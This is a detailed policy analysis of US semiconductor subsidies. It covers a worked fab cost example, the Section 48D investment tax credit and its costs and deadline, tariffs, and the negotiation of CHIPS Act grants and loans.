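In an invented example that ignores ordinary taxes, a company can build a fab abroad for $20 billion or at home for $23 billion. Running it costs $3.0 billion a year abroad and $3.5 billion at home. Either fab would earn $8 billion a year for ten years. All values are as of the opening date, and the discount rate is 8%.

Abroad: 6.71 × (8 − 3.0) − 20 = $13.6 billion

At home: 6.71 × (8 − 3.5) − 23 = $7.2 billion

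Both fabs are profitable, but the company gives up about $6.4 billion by building at home. The extra investment accounts for $3 billion of this and the higher running costs for about $3.4 billion (0.5 × 6.71).

| Tool | What it changes | Value to the company | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% tax credit | Investment | $5.75 billion | Taxpayers |
| 35% tax credit | Investment | $8.05 billion | Taxpayers |
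| 10% grant | Investment | $2.3 billion | Taxpayers |
| $5 billion loan at three points below the market rate, repaid after ten years | Financing cost | About $1 billion | Taxpayers, mainly if the company defaults |
| 20% tariff, with 60% of output sold at home | Price at home | About $6.4 billion | Domestic buyers |

The two credits use the original and current Section 48D rates. The lower rate doesn't quite cover the gap, and the higher one exceeds it by $1.7 billion. The loan is large, but it saves only $150 million a year in interest, which is worth about $1 billion over ten years.

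The tariff affects only the fab's domestic sales, which are $4.8 billion a year. If domestic prices rise by the full tariff, a rate of *t* adds $4.8 billion × *t* to yearly revenue, with a present value of $32.2 billion × *t*. A tariff of about 20% would therefore close the $6.4 billion gap. The required rate depends heavily on where the customers are. If the fab sold only a quarter of its output domestically, close to the US share of world chip consumption, the tariff would have to be 47%.

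In this example, the fab's total cost, including investment and discounted running costs, is about 16% higher at home. If the gap were 30%, it would be $12 billion, which is 50% more than the 35% credit provides. If it were 10%, it would be $4 billion, and even the 25% credit would more than cover it. Whether the US credit looks inadequate or wasteful therefore depends on whether one uses ITIF's or TechInsights' estimate of the gap.

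A company may also build at home before the cost gap has fully closed. The six chipmakers that Varas and colleagues surveyed rated the United States highly for talent, protection of intellectual property and links to existing operations, and the researchers concluded that full cost parity might not be necessary. Huang told the BBC that TSMC expands abroad because customers ask it to and denied that governments were behind the expansion, according to MyJoyOnline's *World's largest chipmaker does not rule out price rises as costs increase*. In the formula, customers who pay extra for American-made chips, or guarantee their orders, raise R as a tariff does. But TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, has said the company built in Arizona "at the urging of the U.S. government", and Patel and colleagues argue that governments are the real customers for its overseas fabs.

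### Cheaper investment or higher prices

A subsidy for investment affects whether a company builds but has little effect on how much the fab produces afterwards. Once the home fab opens, the company has already received the credit, and running the plant still costs $500 million a year more than running the foreign one. If demand collapses, a company that owns both fabs has good reason to idle the one at home. This is a serious weakness of the subsidy if the government wants working production in a crisis.

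A tariff still affects the company's choices after the fab opens. The extra running cost equals about 6% of the example fab's revenue, so even a 7% tariff would give the company a reason to fill domestic orders from the domestic plant. But a tariff doesn't help exports, and a fab built to supply a protected market may be too small to compete anywhere else. ITIF notes that more than 80% of chips are consumed outside the United States. That is somewhat more than the Commerce Secretary's finding implies, but by either figure an American tariff doesn't apply to most customers.

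The two kinds of tool also overlap. In the example, a 25% credit leaves a gap of only $0.6 billion, which a 2% tariff would close. If a government offers the credit and also imposes a 20% tariff, taxpayers and chip buyers each pay to offset nearly the same disadvantage.

### Who pays

Taxpayers fund grants and tax credits, whose cost is easy to see and depends on how much companies build. The cost of a cheap loan is harder to judge. A government that can borrow more cheaply than the chipmaker may lose little if the company repays in full, but taxpayers bear the risk that it won't.

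A tariff raises prices on far more chips than the new fab makes. Suppose domestic customers in the example spend $40 billion a year on similar chips and keep buying the same number. A 20% tariff that raises prices by the full 20% adds $8 billion a year to their bill. The new fab receives only about $1 billion of that. The rest goes to the government as tariff revenue and to other domestic chipmakers, including those whose fabs were already running.

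ITIF's *Trump’s Proposed Tariffs on Taiwanese Semiconductors Would Backfire* cites a review by the economists Pablo Fajgelbaum and Amit Khandelwal, which found that American buyers bore most of the cost of the earlier US tariffs on Chinese goods. Chip buyers probably have even less room to bargain while leading-edge capacity is scarce, and in Zhuo and Tiew's simulation, US customers have few domestic fabs to buy from and absorb the tariff. AI developers would therefore pay more for compute for years before any new fab opens. ITIF warns that companies could respond by moving production that uses chips out of the country. If that cut the example fab's domestic sales from 60% of output to 45%, the tariff needed would rise from 20% to 26%.

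Tariffs can also raise the cost of the fab they are meant to attract. Hutcheson calculated in April 2025 that new US tariffs had raised the cost of importing one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines from $500 million to $604 million, and a fab needs at least two. Suppose half of the $23 billion investment in the example is spent on imported equipment, which also faces a 20% tariff. The home fab then costs another $2.3 billion, and the tariff on chips has to rise to 27% to offset this. Exempting chipmaking equipment avoids this problem but removes some protection for domestic toolmakers.

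### Late openings

McKinsey finds that fabs in Taiwan and mainland China usually start production 12 to 16 months after construction begins, while American and European projects typically take more than 24. Patel and colleagues report that US permits take about twice as long as Taiwanese ones, though McKinsey considers permits a smaller problem because companies can build some parts of a fab while they wait.

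Suppose the home fab in the example opens a year late, after the company has spent the full $23 billion. If its ten years of sales move back a year, the delay costs $2.2 billion. If customers have gone elsewhere and the first year's sales never return, the delay costs $4.2 billion. In that second case, the gap reaches $10.5 billion, which is more than the 35% credit covers, and a tariff alone would have to be 38% to close it.

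The example assumes equal revenue every year, but a new process earns the most when few companies can offer it, so real losses could be larger. A government could therefore help chipmakers considerably by speeding up construction, which would cost far less than another grant.

### Doubts about whether a policy will last

C.C. Wei, who runs TSMC, said in July 2026 that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years. A company deciding today therefore has to guess what trade policy will be in the 2030s. With a tax credit, the company is exposed to a change in policy only until it receives the money. A tariff helps the new fab only if it is still in force when production starts, and it then has to stay in place while the fab recovers its cost.

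Even a modest chance of repeal greatly raises the tariff needed to persuade a company to build. If the company in the example expects a 10% chance each year that the government will abolish the tariff for good, the rate needed to close the gap rises from 20% to 32%, counting only the risk after the fab opens. If the tariff could also be repealed during four years of construction, about what TSMC's first Arizona fab took from announcement to production, the rate rises to 48%. Buyers would pay the whole 48% from the first day, although it would be worth no more to the company than a 20% tariff with no risk of repeal.

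### When prices rise by less than the tariff

Foreign chipmakers may absorb part of a tariff to keep their customers. If prices at home rise by only half the tariff, the rate must be about 39% for the home fab to be as profitable as the foreign one was before the tariff.

If a company would otherwise import chips from its own foreign fab, the tariff also reduces what that fab earns. With half the tariff passed on, a rate of about 22% makes the two sites equally attractive. But each is then worth $10.7 billion, nearly $3 billion less than the foreign fab was worth before the tariff. Because the tariff closes the gap partly by lowering the foreign fab's value, the company may choose the home site and still build less.

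## The US investment tax credit for chip factories

Most federal money for American chip factories comes through the Section 48D credit, although the grants in the same law are better known. Congress set aside $39 billion for the CHIPS Act's grants and loans. The credit has no limit, and the Cato Institute calculates from official estimates that it will cost more than $70 billion even if it expires on schedule. In the worked example above, a 35% credit more than closed the gap between a home fab and a foreign one. The real credit is worth less than the headline rate implies because it usually arrives later than in the example and reduces a company's other tax deductions.

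### Who can claim it, and for what

Section 48D, the Internal Revenue Code's *Advanced manufacturing investment credit*, is open to any taxpayer that is not a "foreign entity of concern", a category aimed mainly at companies with ties to the Chinese state. The final regulations, the IRS's *Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit Rules Under Sections 48D and 50* (2024), extend the category to any company in which such entities together hold at least 25% of the votes, so three Chinese state firms with 10% each would disqualify a company. TSMC and Samsung can claim the credit on the same terms as Intel, though a company that materially expands chipmaking in China within ten years generally has to repay it.

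The credit applies only to investment in a facility whose main purpose is making semiconductors or the machines that produce them. The law calls this an "advanced manufacturing facility" but sets no technical standard for "advanced", so a fab making chips for car windows gets the same rate as one making AI processors. The IRS counts wafer production, chip fabrication and packaging as semiconductor manufacturing, so a leading-edge fab, a plant for high-bandwidth memory and an advanced packaging plant can all qualify.

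The credit covers physical property in the facility that is integral to production and depreciable, meaning the company can deduct its cost from taxable profits over time. This includes most of the cost of a fab, such as the building and its machines. Land doesn't qualify, because companies can't depreciate it. The law also excludes offices and second-hand machines.

The chipmaker does not have to own every facility that qualifies for the credit. Holland & Knight, a law firm, gives the example of a plant that extracts nitrogen from the air and supplies it to a fab next door. Another company can own the nitrogen plant and claim the credit for it, as long as the plant is on the fab's site or on adjoining land. Land still counts as adjoining if a road, railway or stream separates it from the fab's site.

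### How the credit becomes cash

A company normally earns the credit in the year the property enters service, even if it spent the money years earlier. If a fab takes four years to build, that delay is long, so the company can choose to claim "progress expenditures" during construction. When a supplier is building a machine for the company, payments count only up to the share of the work the supplier has completed. One commenter told the IRS that some toolmakers want as much as 90% of the price in the first year, and asked for a more generous limit. The agency refused, partly because the same rule governs other investment credits.

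Direct pay matters most to a company that is building several fabs and making little profit. If the company chooses it, the IRS treats the credit as tax already paid and refunds whatever exceeds the company's tax bill. Suppose a company puts $10 billion of property into service at the 35% rate and owes $1 billion in tax. Its credit is $3.5 billion, so it pays no tax and receives $2.5 billion in cash. Partnerships can also collect the money directly, which helps joint ventures. A company that claims too much has to return the excess, plus a 20% penalty unless it shows reasonable cause.

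A company still has to wait for its refund, because the Internal Revenue Code treats the payment as made when the tax return is due or when the company files it, whichever is later. A company with a calendar tax year that opens a fab in January 2026 would get nothing before April 2027, unless it had claimed progress expenditures. At the 8% discount rate in the earlier example, a one-year wait cuts the value of the $8.05 billion credit to about $7.45 billion.

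The company also has to subtract the credit from the cost it depreciates. On $100 of investment, a 35% credit leaves $65 to deduct. At the 21% federal corporate tax rate, the lost deductions eventually cost $7.35 (0.21 × 35), so the net benefit is about $27.65. A company with no taxable profits loses less because it has less use for the deductions.

### Starting by the end of 2026

The credit does not apply to property whose construction begins after 31 December 2026. Holland & Knight describe two ways a company can show that it began construction in time.

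The physical work test requires significant physical work on the property. Pouring a foundation counts, and so does building a custom machine in a supplier's factory if the company signed a binding contract for it beforehand. Design, financing, permits and clearing the site do not count, and neither does signing a contract if no work follows. The test sets no minimum spending.

The other route is to pay or incur at least 5% of the property's total cost by the deadline, which is $1 billion for a $20 billion fab. The IRS measures the 5% against the final cost, so an overrun can bring the company's spending below the threshold. If the fab ends up costing $25 billion, the same $1 billion is only 4%. A company that relies on this route has good reason to spend well over the minimum.

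Either way, the company must keep construction going. The rules presume that it has done so if the property enters service within ten calendar years, or by 31 December 2036 for a 2026 start. If it enters service later, the company must use the facts of the case to prove continuous work or effort.

These rules make the deadline much less strict than it sounds. A company that pours a foundation in December 2026 can pause, see how the market develops and still collect 35% on a fab that opens in 2036. For a large chipmaker with a site ready, starting construction is a cheap way to keep open the possibility of claiming billions of dollars. A smaller company that has not yet chosen a site or obtained its permits cannot do this, so the deadline probably matters most to newcomers and to projects not yet planned.

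### Materials and chip design

The IRS had to decide how far up the supply chain "semiconductor manufacturing" goes. It included growing the silicon crystals that companies slice into wafers, a step that the Commerce Department left out of its definition for the grants. The IRS excluded polysilicon, the purified raw material for those crystals, along with other materials that chipmaking consumes or transforms. One odd result is that a nitrogen plant beside a fab can qualify, while a distant factory that makes specialised chemicals for the same fab cannot.

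Suppliers want Congress to extend the credit to chipmaking materials. H.R. 6055, a House bill, would cover materials that end up in the chip, such as packaging substrates, and specialised ones that do not, such as process chemicals and cleaning agents. According to the bill-tracking site Congress Docket, the Treasury would have to publish a list of eligible materials and update it every year. This would subsidise inputs a domestic fab needs in a crisis, but it would also give chemical companies a reason to lobby for a place on the list.

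The credit also excludes chip design, because most of the cost of design is engineers' time and computing. According to Congress Docket's summary, another House bill, H.R. 802, would add a 25% credit for design spending, including wages and rented computers. ITIF's *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Need To Be Extended and Broadened* supports a design credit at the same rate. It estimates that designing one of the newest 2-nanometre chips costs $725 million or more, and that American companies will spend $400 billion to $500 billion on design and related activities over ten years. If all of that spending qualified, a 25% credit would cost $100 billion to $125 billion, well above the official estimate for the factory credit.

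The argument for a design credit is weaker than the one for fabs. American companies already lead the world in designing AI chips, and the subsidy for fabs is justified by the higher cost of building and running factories in the United States. A design credit would pay Nvidia for work it already does at great profit and leave it just as dependent on TSMC.

The IRS declined to say whether making chips in space could qualify for the investment tax credit. Leddy's *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion* describes a pair of bills that would make clear that it does.

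### From 25% to 35%

The credit grew out of a bill that Senators Mike Crapo, an Idaho Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced in 2021. In 2022 the CHIPS Act set the rate at 25%. In May 2025 Representative Claudia Tenney proposed in *H.R. 3204* (2025) to raise the rate to 35% and move the construction deadline to 31 December 2030. That summer Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a reconciliation law that adopted the higher rate but left the deadline at the end of 2026.

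The higher rate depends on when property enters service, not when the company decided to build, so the owner of a half-built $20 billion fab gained $2 billion for a decision it had already made. A company about to put $10 billion of equipment into service in December 2025 could gain an extra $1 billion by waiting until January. The original credit also rewarded past decisions, since it covered work done after 9 August 2022 on fabs already under construction.

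A later deadline would have done more to attract new projects, because a company that had not yet found a site in mid-2025 had only about 18 months to break ground. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, made a similar argument in November 2026. According to the South Korean news site iNews24, he thinks a long-lasting credit brings in more investment than a short-lived one at a higher rate, and he wants the US credit to run until 2032.

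### What it costs

When the CHIPS Act passed, congressional forecasters expected the credit to cost $24.3 billion between 2022 and 2031. At a rate of 25%, that implies about $97 billion of qualifying investment over the period. Companies have since announced more than $825 billion of investment in over 160 projects, iNews24 reports. They won't build all of it, but the forecast was far too low.

Official estimates have risen since. The forecast for 2025 went from $6.6 billion to $8 billion, and raising the credit's rate to 35% added an estimated $14.9 billion to the total cost. Cato concludes that the official figures now imply a total of more than $70 billion under current law, nearly three times the original forecast. The original forecast and the estimate for the higher rate add up to $39.2 billion, so most of the remaining $30 billion or so presumably comes from companies using the credit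 more than forecasters first expected.

CHIPS Communities United, a coalition of labour and community groups, estimates the credits at $205.6 billion under current law. Cato thinks this is probably too high because the estimate is based on announced investments, which companies can delay or cancel. Some of these investments may also be for research centres and offices that do not qualify, or for fabs that will miss the construction deadline. At 35%, credits of $205.6 billion would require about $587 billion of qualifying investment, or 71% of all announced investment. The official total requires only about $200 billion, or roughly a quarter.

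The true figure could easily lie between the two. If three-quarters of TSMC's $265 billion in American commitments earned the 35% credit, TSMC's credits alone would roughly equal the official total. But some of its fabs may start too late to qualify, and TSMC put its first one into service under the old rate.

Cato estimates that a permanent credit would cost $125 billion to $325 billion over ten years, basing the low end on official figures and the high end on outside ones. Industry projections suggest a cost in the upper part of that range. SEMI, the trade association for chipmakers' suppliers, expects American investment in fabs and advanced packaging to grow from $24 billion in 2025 to as much as $81 billion a year by 2030, according to Read, in *SEMI Brings Semiconductor Industry Tax Leaders to Capitol Hill to Urge Congress*. If investment stayed at $81 billion a year, a 35% credit would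 cost about $28 billion a year, or $280 billion over a decade. SEMI offers the projection as a reason to extend the credit.

### Who has claimed it

Tax returns are confidential, so public information about claims comes mainly from what companies tell their shareholders. Cato searched company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, from August 2022 to November 2026. It found at least 28 listed companies that had claimed the credit or expected to. Nineteen gave amounts, which totaled at least $14.7 billion.

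Intel accounts for $9.9 billion of the disclosed total, or about two-thirds. In 2025 it recorded $5.4 billion in credits, seven times the $769 million in CHIPS Act grants it reported that year. Intel, Texas Instruments, Wolfspeed and Applied Materials together account for 90% of the total.

Several of the largest investors are missing. Samsung and SK hynix do not file with the regulator, and TSMC and Micron report the credit in one sum with grants. Cato fills some of the gaps with other estimates:

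| Company | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $9.9 billion | Credits disclosed so far |
| Texas Instruments | $1.6 billion | Cash benefits so far, out of $6 billion to $8 billion expected for three projects |
| TSMC | $16.25 billion | Estimate for its Arizona site, January 2025 |
| Micron | About $16 billion | Estimate for the first two of four planned fabs in New York state |
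| Samsung | $11.25 billion | Estimate for its Texas project, January 2025 |

The figures for TSMC and Samsung are probably too low because they predate the rate increase. At 35%, the same investment would earn TSMC a credit of up to $22.75 billion, though any property already in service would qualify for only 25%.

The disclosed claims also provide little information about AI. Texas Instruments and Wolfspeed mostly make mature chips, and Intel mainly makes its own processors for PCs and servers. The public cannot see the claims of the companies that matter most for AI processors and high-bandwidth memory. Nobody can measure from company filings what share of the credit pays for AI hardware, though Cato may be right that the share is growing.

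### Automatic money

Supporters value the credit mostly because companies can rely on it. ITIF points out that applicants for CHIPS Act grants did not know how much they would get or how long negotiations would take, but they knew the tax credit would cover 25% of their investment. A company can include that amount in its calculations before it chooses a site. The credit also grows with the project, so a chipmaker that adds a second production line gets more without asking the government for it, and a small toolmaker gets the same rate as Intel.

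Officials also do not choose who receives the credit, so there is less room for favouritism and a new administration has fewer individual deals to reopen. Lobbying continues, as the campaigns over materials and design show, but lobbyists have to argue over general definitions that apply to everyone, which is healthier than arguing over individual factories.

The same features make the credit expensive and hard to target. Because it has no cap, Congress learns the total cost only after companies have made their decisions. Because it is based on spending rather than output, taxpayers cover 35 cents of every dollar of qualifying cost overruns. The credit also pays the same rate for a fab that would keep AI development going during a blockade of Taiwan as for one that adds to a glut of ordinary chips. Leading-edge fabs receive far more money, but only because they cost more.

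The credit also pays for projects that companies had already planned. The cost to taxpayers of each extra dollar of investment is the credit's rate, 35%, divided by the share of subsidised investment that would not have happened without it. If that share is half, taxpayers pay 70 cents for each extra dollar (0.35 ÷ 0.5). If it is a fifth, they pay $1.75. If Cato is right that most of the investment would have gone ahead anyway, the cost is above 70 cents. Supporters could accept that price for a fab that protects the country against losing Taiwan's chips, but the price is much harder to defend for chips that friendly countries make in large numbers.

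Another weakness of the credit as a tool of AI governance is that the government gets almost nothing in return apart from the limits on China. It cannot require companies that claim the credit to reserve output for emergencies, keep a registry of AI chips or build meters into the chips. Congress could offer a higher rate to fabs that accept such terms, but the government would then have to check compliance, and companies would lose some of the certainty that makes the credit attractive.

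### Congress and the deadline

As of early December 2026, Congress had not extended the credit, although many members of both parties want to. Republican Brian Fitzpatrick and Democrat Brendan Boyle introduced H.R. 6055 in November 2025. The bill would move the construction deadline to 31 December 2031 and also cover materials. SEMI (2025) backed it from the start. The related Senate bill covers materials but, according to Leddy, does not extend the deadline.

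The industry's campaign intensified in 2026. On 14 May, SEMI (2026) and 23 of its member companies wrote to Congress asking it to extend the credit for several years. The same day, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and 17 other business groups sent a letter asking Congress to extend the credit and let design and research qualify, according to SIA's *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit* (2026). In July, SEMI brought executives to Washington to meet members of the tax committees.

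Crapo and Wyden, now the chairman and senior Democrat of the Senate Finance Committee, which writes tax law in the Senate, responded on 5 August. The committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit* promises to work with colleagues in both chambers on an extension, but gives no new date and does not endorse a particular bill. Wyden has also proposed new taxes on data centres, which is the sort of contradiction Cato complains about. The two policies can coexist if the aim is to change where companies make chips, but they have opposite effects on the cost of AI.

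On 19 November, Republican John Cornyn of Texas and Democrat Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced S. 5809, which would extend the deadline by five years. Cornyn announced the bill in *Cornyn, Kelly Introduce Bill to Incentivize Domestic Semiconductor Manufacturing, Outcompete China* (Targeted News Service, 2026). Samsung's main American fabs are in Texas, and TSMC's are in Arizona. The bill went to Crapo and Wyden's committee, and two days later the SIA called on Congress to pass it before the end of the year, iNews24 reports.

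A bill like this usually has to be attached to a larger one to pass. The obvious candidate is the bill Congress must pass by 11 December to keep the government open, and Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026) lists the chip credit among the tax measures it could include. By 4 December, however, negotiators were discussing a stopgap of about three months, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) had predicted that a short stopgap would include only narrow extensions of other programmes, which would leave less room for a tax package.

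*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) suggests that Democrats may now prefer to wait for a better deal. It also says there is little urgency, since Congress often lets tax breaks expire and then restores them retroactively, and that enlarging the credit is harder to pass than a simple extension. The SIA seems prepared for a delay. In its *John Forsyth, Cirrus Logic President and CEO, Elected Chair*, SIA chief executive Michael Robbins mentioned extending the credit and a new Congress together.

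A short lapse in the credit would do little harm to companies that can start construction before 2027. Other companies would have to start in 2027 without knowing whether the credit will return, or wait and lose time. If Congress then restored the credit retroactively, the companies that started during the lapse would receive 35% of the cost of fabs they were willing to start without a guaranteed subsidy.

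## Grants and loans under the CHIPS Act

A company that meets the rules gets the Section 48D credit automatically, but it has to negotiate for a CHIPS Act grant. In 2022 Congress gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for manufacturing incentives and let officials decide which projects to support, by how much and on what terms. Up to $6 billion of this could back loans and loan guarantees. A guarantee commits the government to repay a private lender if the borrower defaults. Congress reserved $2 billion for mature chips and later moved $3.5 billion into Secure Enclave, a programme to make leading-edge chips for the military and intelligence agencies.

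### From application to payment

The Commerce Department's new CHIPS Program Office published its call for applications in February 2023. Companies had to describe their finances, customers, suppliers, construction plans and security risks. Officials gave the most weight to a project's effect on economic and national security, according to *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. They also considered commercial prospects, the company's finances, technical readiness, workforce plans and wider benefits such as investment in the local community. By July 2025 they had chosen 40 projects at 19 companies from 103 applications.

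Many grant programmes score each application and fund those with the highest totals. The CHIPS office set a minimum standard for each criterion but did not score applications. Schmidt, its director, said in Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?* that a scoring formula might have excluded TSMC for a reason nobody had foreseen.

When officials liked a project, they and the company signed nonbinding preliminary terms that set out the amount and the payment schedule. Officials then did due diligence, using outside data and site visits to check the company's claims, while lawyers negotiated the final contract. TSMC signed preliminary terms in April 2024 and a final award that November.

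Even then, the company has to spend its own money first. The department reimburses it when it reaches milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or producing a minimum number of wafers. A company can miss a milestone's expected date without penalty, but if it misses the later due date, it loses that payment. If it misses the project's final deadline, the department can demand earlier payments back. These terms protect taxpayers from paying for an unfinished fab, but the delay in payment makes the grant less valuable. At the 8% discount rate used earlier, a dollar that arrives three years after the company spends it is worth 79 cents.

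### The smallest award that would secure a project

Officials estimated the return a project would earn without a grant, then calculated the grant needed to raise it to the minimum the company would accept. They took into account the tax credit, state and local subsidies, and risks to profits. In the worked example above, the 25% credit left the home fab about $0.6 billion short, so a grant of about 3% of the investment would have been enough. If the gap before the credit had been $12 billion, the fab would have needed a grant of $6.25 billion, or 27% of the investment. The company knows the size of the gap far better than the government does, and it can get a larger grant by exaggerating it.

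The office's main answer was "upside sharing", which requires a company to pay the government part of any profit above an agreed threshold. GAO found such agreements for 27 of the 40 projects, with a median government share of 22%. Officials did not expect to collect much, but wanted the agreements to encourage honest forecasts. The penalty for understating profits looks weak, because a company that hid a dollar of future profit to win another dollar of grant would give back at most 22 cents at the median rate.

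Officials also checked companies' claims with customers and investors. Schmidt called the process as much art as science. Grants were still generally supposed to cover 5% to 15% of a project's capital cost, and grants and loans together no more than 35%. Awards above $3 billion for one project needed extra approval.

These calculations soon became outdated because Congress raised the tax credit from 25% to 35% after officials had set the size of most awards. On TSMC's original $65 billion plan, the increase could be worth up to $6.5 billion, nearly as much as its grant. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) found no award that the government had publicly reduced as of July 2026.

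### Bargaining with companies that could build elsewhere

The leading-edge companies together asked for $70 billion to $75 billion. Todd Fisher, the office's chief investment officer, said its first offers, in late 2023, led to months of argument over the amounts and how early the money would arrive. TSMC could expand in Taiwan instead, and Micron had fabs in Singapore, Taiwan and Japan. The five companies eventually received about $26 billion.

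A limited budget helped the officials negotiate, because money that one company turned down could go to a rival. But they also needed agreements with particular companies and had little time left before a possible change of administration.

The officials' main aim with TSMC was to secure three fabs. Fisher argued in ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026) that a company with three fabs on a site would almost certainly add a fourth and then aim for six, to gain economies of scale. The office therefore chose not to pay for a fourth. It supported the first fab, which TSMC had started before the CHIPS Act passed, and used that money to bargain for the next two. The first fab's award was $2.9 billion, a quarter of TSMC's grants and loans. If TSMC would have finished that fab without the award, the money was worthwhile only if it helped to secure the other two.

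| Company | Grants | Loans | Main projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.87 billion | None | Plants in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon |
| TSMC | $6.57 billion | $5 billion | Three leading-edge fabs in Arizona |
| Micron | $6.44 billion | None | Memory fabs in Idaho, New York and Virginia |
| Samsung | $4.75 billion | None | Fabs and a research centre in Texas |
| Texas Instruments | $1.61 billion | None | Fabs in Texas and Utah |
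| GlobalFoundries | $1.59 billion | None | Plants in New York and Vermont |
| SK hynix | $0.46 billion | $0.5 billion | Memory packaging plant in Indiana |
| Amkor | $0.41 billion | None | Advanced packaging plant in Arizona |

These are the largest awards in GAO's July 2025 list. TSMC's grant covered about 10% of its planned $65 billion investment, and Samsung's covered 12.8% of $37 billion. Across all the projects, awards ranged from 4.6% to 38.8% of expected capital costs, with a median of 14.2%. The project with the largest share had national security benefits and could not claim the tax credit.

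In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick told senators that grants of 4% or less of a company's planned investment would be "more appropriate". TSMC and Micron got below that level by announcing larger investments, without giving up any grant money, and Micron received another $275 million. Micron's grants are now less than 4% of its planned investment, which implies a total of more than $160 billion. The percentage is a poor measure of whether taxpayers got a better deal, because a company can lower it by announcing fabs that it may never build.

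### Loans

The $6 billion that Congress allowed for credit could support up to $75 billion of loans and guarantees. This is possible because, under a 1990 law, the federal budget records what the government expects to lose on a loan, not the amount it lends:

Budget cost = amount lent − present value of expected repayments

Officials discount the expected repayments at the government's borrowing rate and allow for defaults. If they lend $5 billion and expect to get back $4.6 billion in present value, the loan uses $400 million of the appropriation, or 8% of the amount lent. At that average cost, $6 billion supports $75 billion of lending. With riskier borrowers and an average cost of 20%, it would support only $30 billion. If defaults are worse than officials expected, taxpayers cover the difference.

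By July 2026 only three companies had agreed to borrow, for a total of $6.8 billion, or 9% of the limit, probably because large chipmakers can already borrow cheaply. If TSMC's $5 billion federal loan cost one percentage point less than its own bonds, the saving over ten years would be worth about $340 million, which is small compared with a $6.6 billion grant.

Federal credit helps weaker companies more than stronger ones. The third borrower, USA Rare Earth, received a $1.3 billion loan, nearly five times its grant, for mining, processing and magnet production. But lending to weaker companies costs the government more and risks embarrassing officials. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS*, Kim, the CHIPS office's former chief economist, recalled the fear of repeating Solyndra, a solar manufacturer that failed after receiving a federally backed loan. Fisher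 objects that the same loan programme also backed Tesla, and that government money achieves little if officials avoid every risk that private lenders avoid.

### What officials could do with discretion

The best argument for negotiated grants is that officials can ask for things a tax credit does not reward. Fisher told ChinaTalk that officials pressed companies to build additional fabs, bring particular technologies to the United States and change how much stock they held. Officials could also favour the most advanced chips. According to the Congressional Research Service, about 59% of the grant money awarded by January 2025 was for leading-edge logic chips and another 20% was for leading-edge memory.

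Advanced packaging is a good example. Fisher said that companies were not considering large packaging plants in the United States for the first year or so, and that the office would not have attracted Amkor if it had not deliberately pursued the packaging industry. The grants to Amkor and SK hynix came to $865 million, less than 3% of the total. That is a small price for filling this gap in the supply chain, although both projects could also benefit from the tax credit.

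The office also supported Intel and Samsung, even though TSMC was well ahead, because it did not want customers to depend on one foundry. It offered to help pay for adapting chip designs to another company's manufacturing process, and by April 2026 one recipient had received $32.1 million for such work. Fabs built with grants would still need customers, but officials had no money to guarantee orders, so Fisher could only try to persuade Nvidia, Apple and others to use a second supplier.

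Ben Schwartz, another former official, argues in ChinaTalk's *The CHIPS Act and National Security* that uncertainty about how much money companies would get, and when, drew in more private investment than a straightforward tax break would have. Companies competing for limited funds plausibly offered to invest more. But TSMC gave uncertainty about its grant as one reason for delaying its second Arizona fab by at least a year.

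### Delay and added requirements

The government finalized its first award in September 2024, 25 months after the CHIPS Act passed. Officials had to create an office to run the program, and writing the call for applications took about six months, half of it spent negotiating with other parts of the government. Intel did not submit its last application until September 2023.

Fisher told Statecraft that negotiating the amounts and milestones took longest, followed by the contracts. Companies wanted to know when the government could stop paying and who would be running the programme in ten years. In one meeting, government lawyers had to explain to TSMC a law requiring federally funded travellers to use American airlines. When Schmidt asked a TSMC lawyer how its contract with Japan compared, the lawyer said there was no contract and that Japan paid once TSMC submitted proof of its investment.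 Schmidt suspected this was a simplification, but he now thinks a future American programme should drop a quarter to half of the contract terms at the outset.

The journalist Ezra Klein criticised the programme as "everything-bagel liberalism", meaning that officials had added too many social goals to an industrial policy. The best-known example was a requirement for large applicants to plan childcare for their workers. Schmidt estimated that he spent about 30 minutes on childcare in hundreds of hours of negotiation. A 1931 wage rule that Congress had applied to the programme caused far more trouble. A company that took a grant for a fab already under construction might have to check what contractors had paid 20,000 workers who had since left the site.

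The former officials are defending their own work, but they distinguish requirements they could waive from those that another agency or a court enforced. Environmental reviews could also have caused long delays, until Congress exempted most of the projects in 2024. Scissors (2025), writing for the conservative American Enterprise Institute in *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?*, objects to social goals even when they cause no delay. He argues that extra opportunities for certain groups of workers had no security purpose and might have kept out better candidates.

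The time staff spent on the largest companies also left them less for small ones. The office could choose which companies to fund, so it could have supported makers of specialised chemicals, which the tax credit excludes. Schmidt said that it had struggled to do so, and that most of those deals were unfinished when the Biden administration ended.

### Lobbying and favouritism

Scissors accepts that the CHIPS Act raised private investment but warns that officials and companies both gain an interest in keeping subsidies after the need has passed. Negotiated grants also give each company a reason to seek special treatment. Fisher said the office hired its own financial advisers because applicants could bring in banks such as Goldman Sachs. Federal auditors later found that the department had no documented fraud risk profile for the programme, according to MeriTalk's *Watchdog Urges Stronger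 Fraud Controls for CHIPS Program*.

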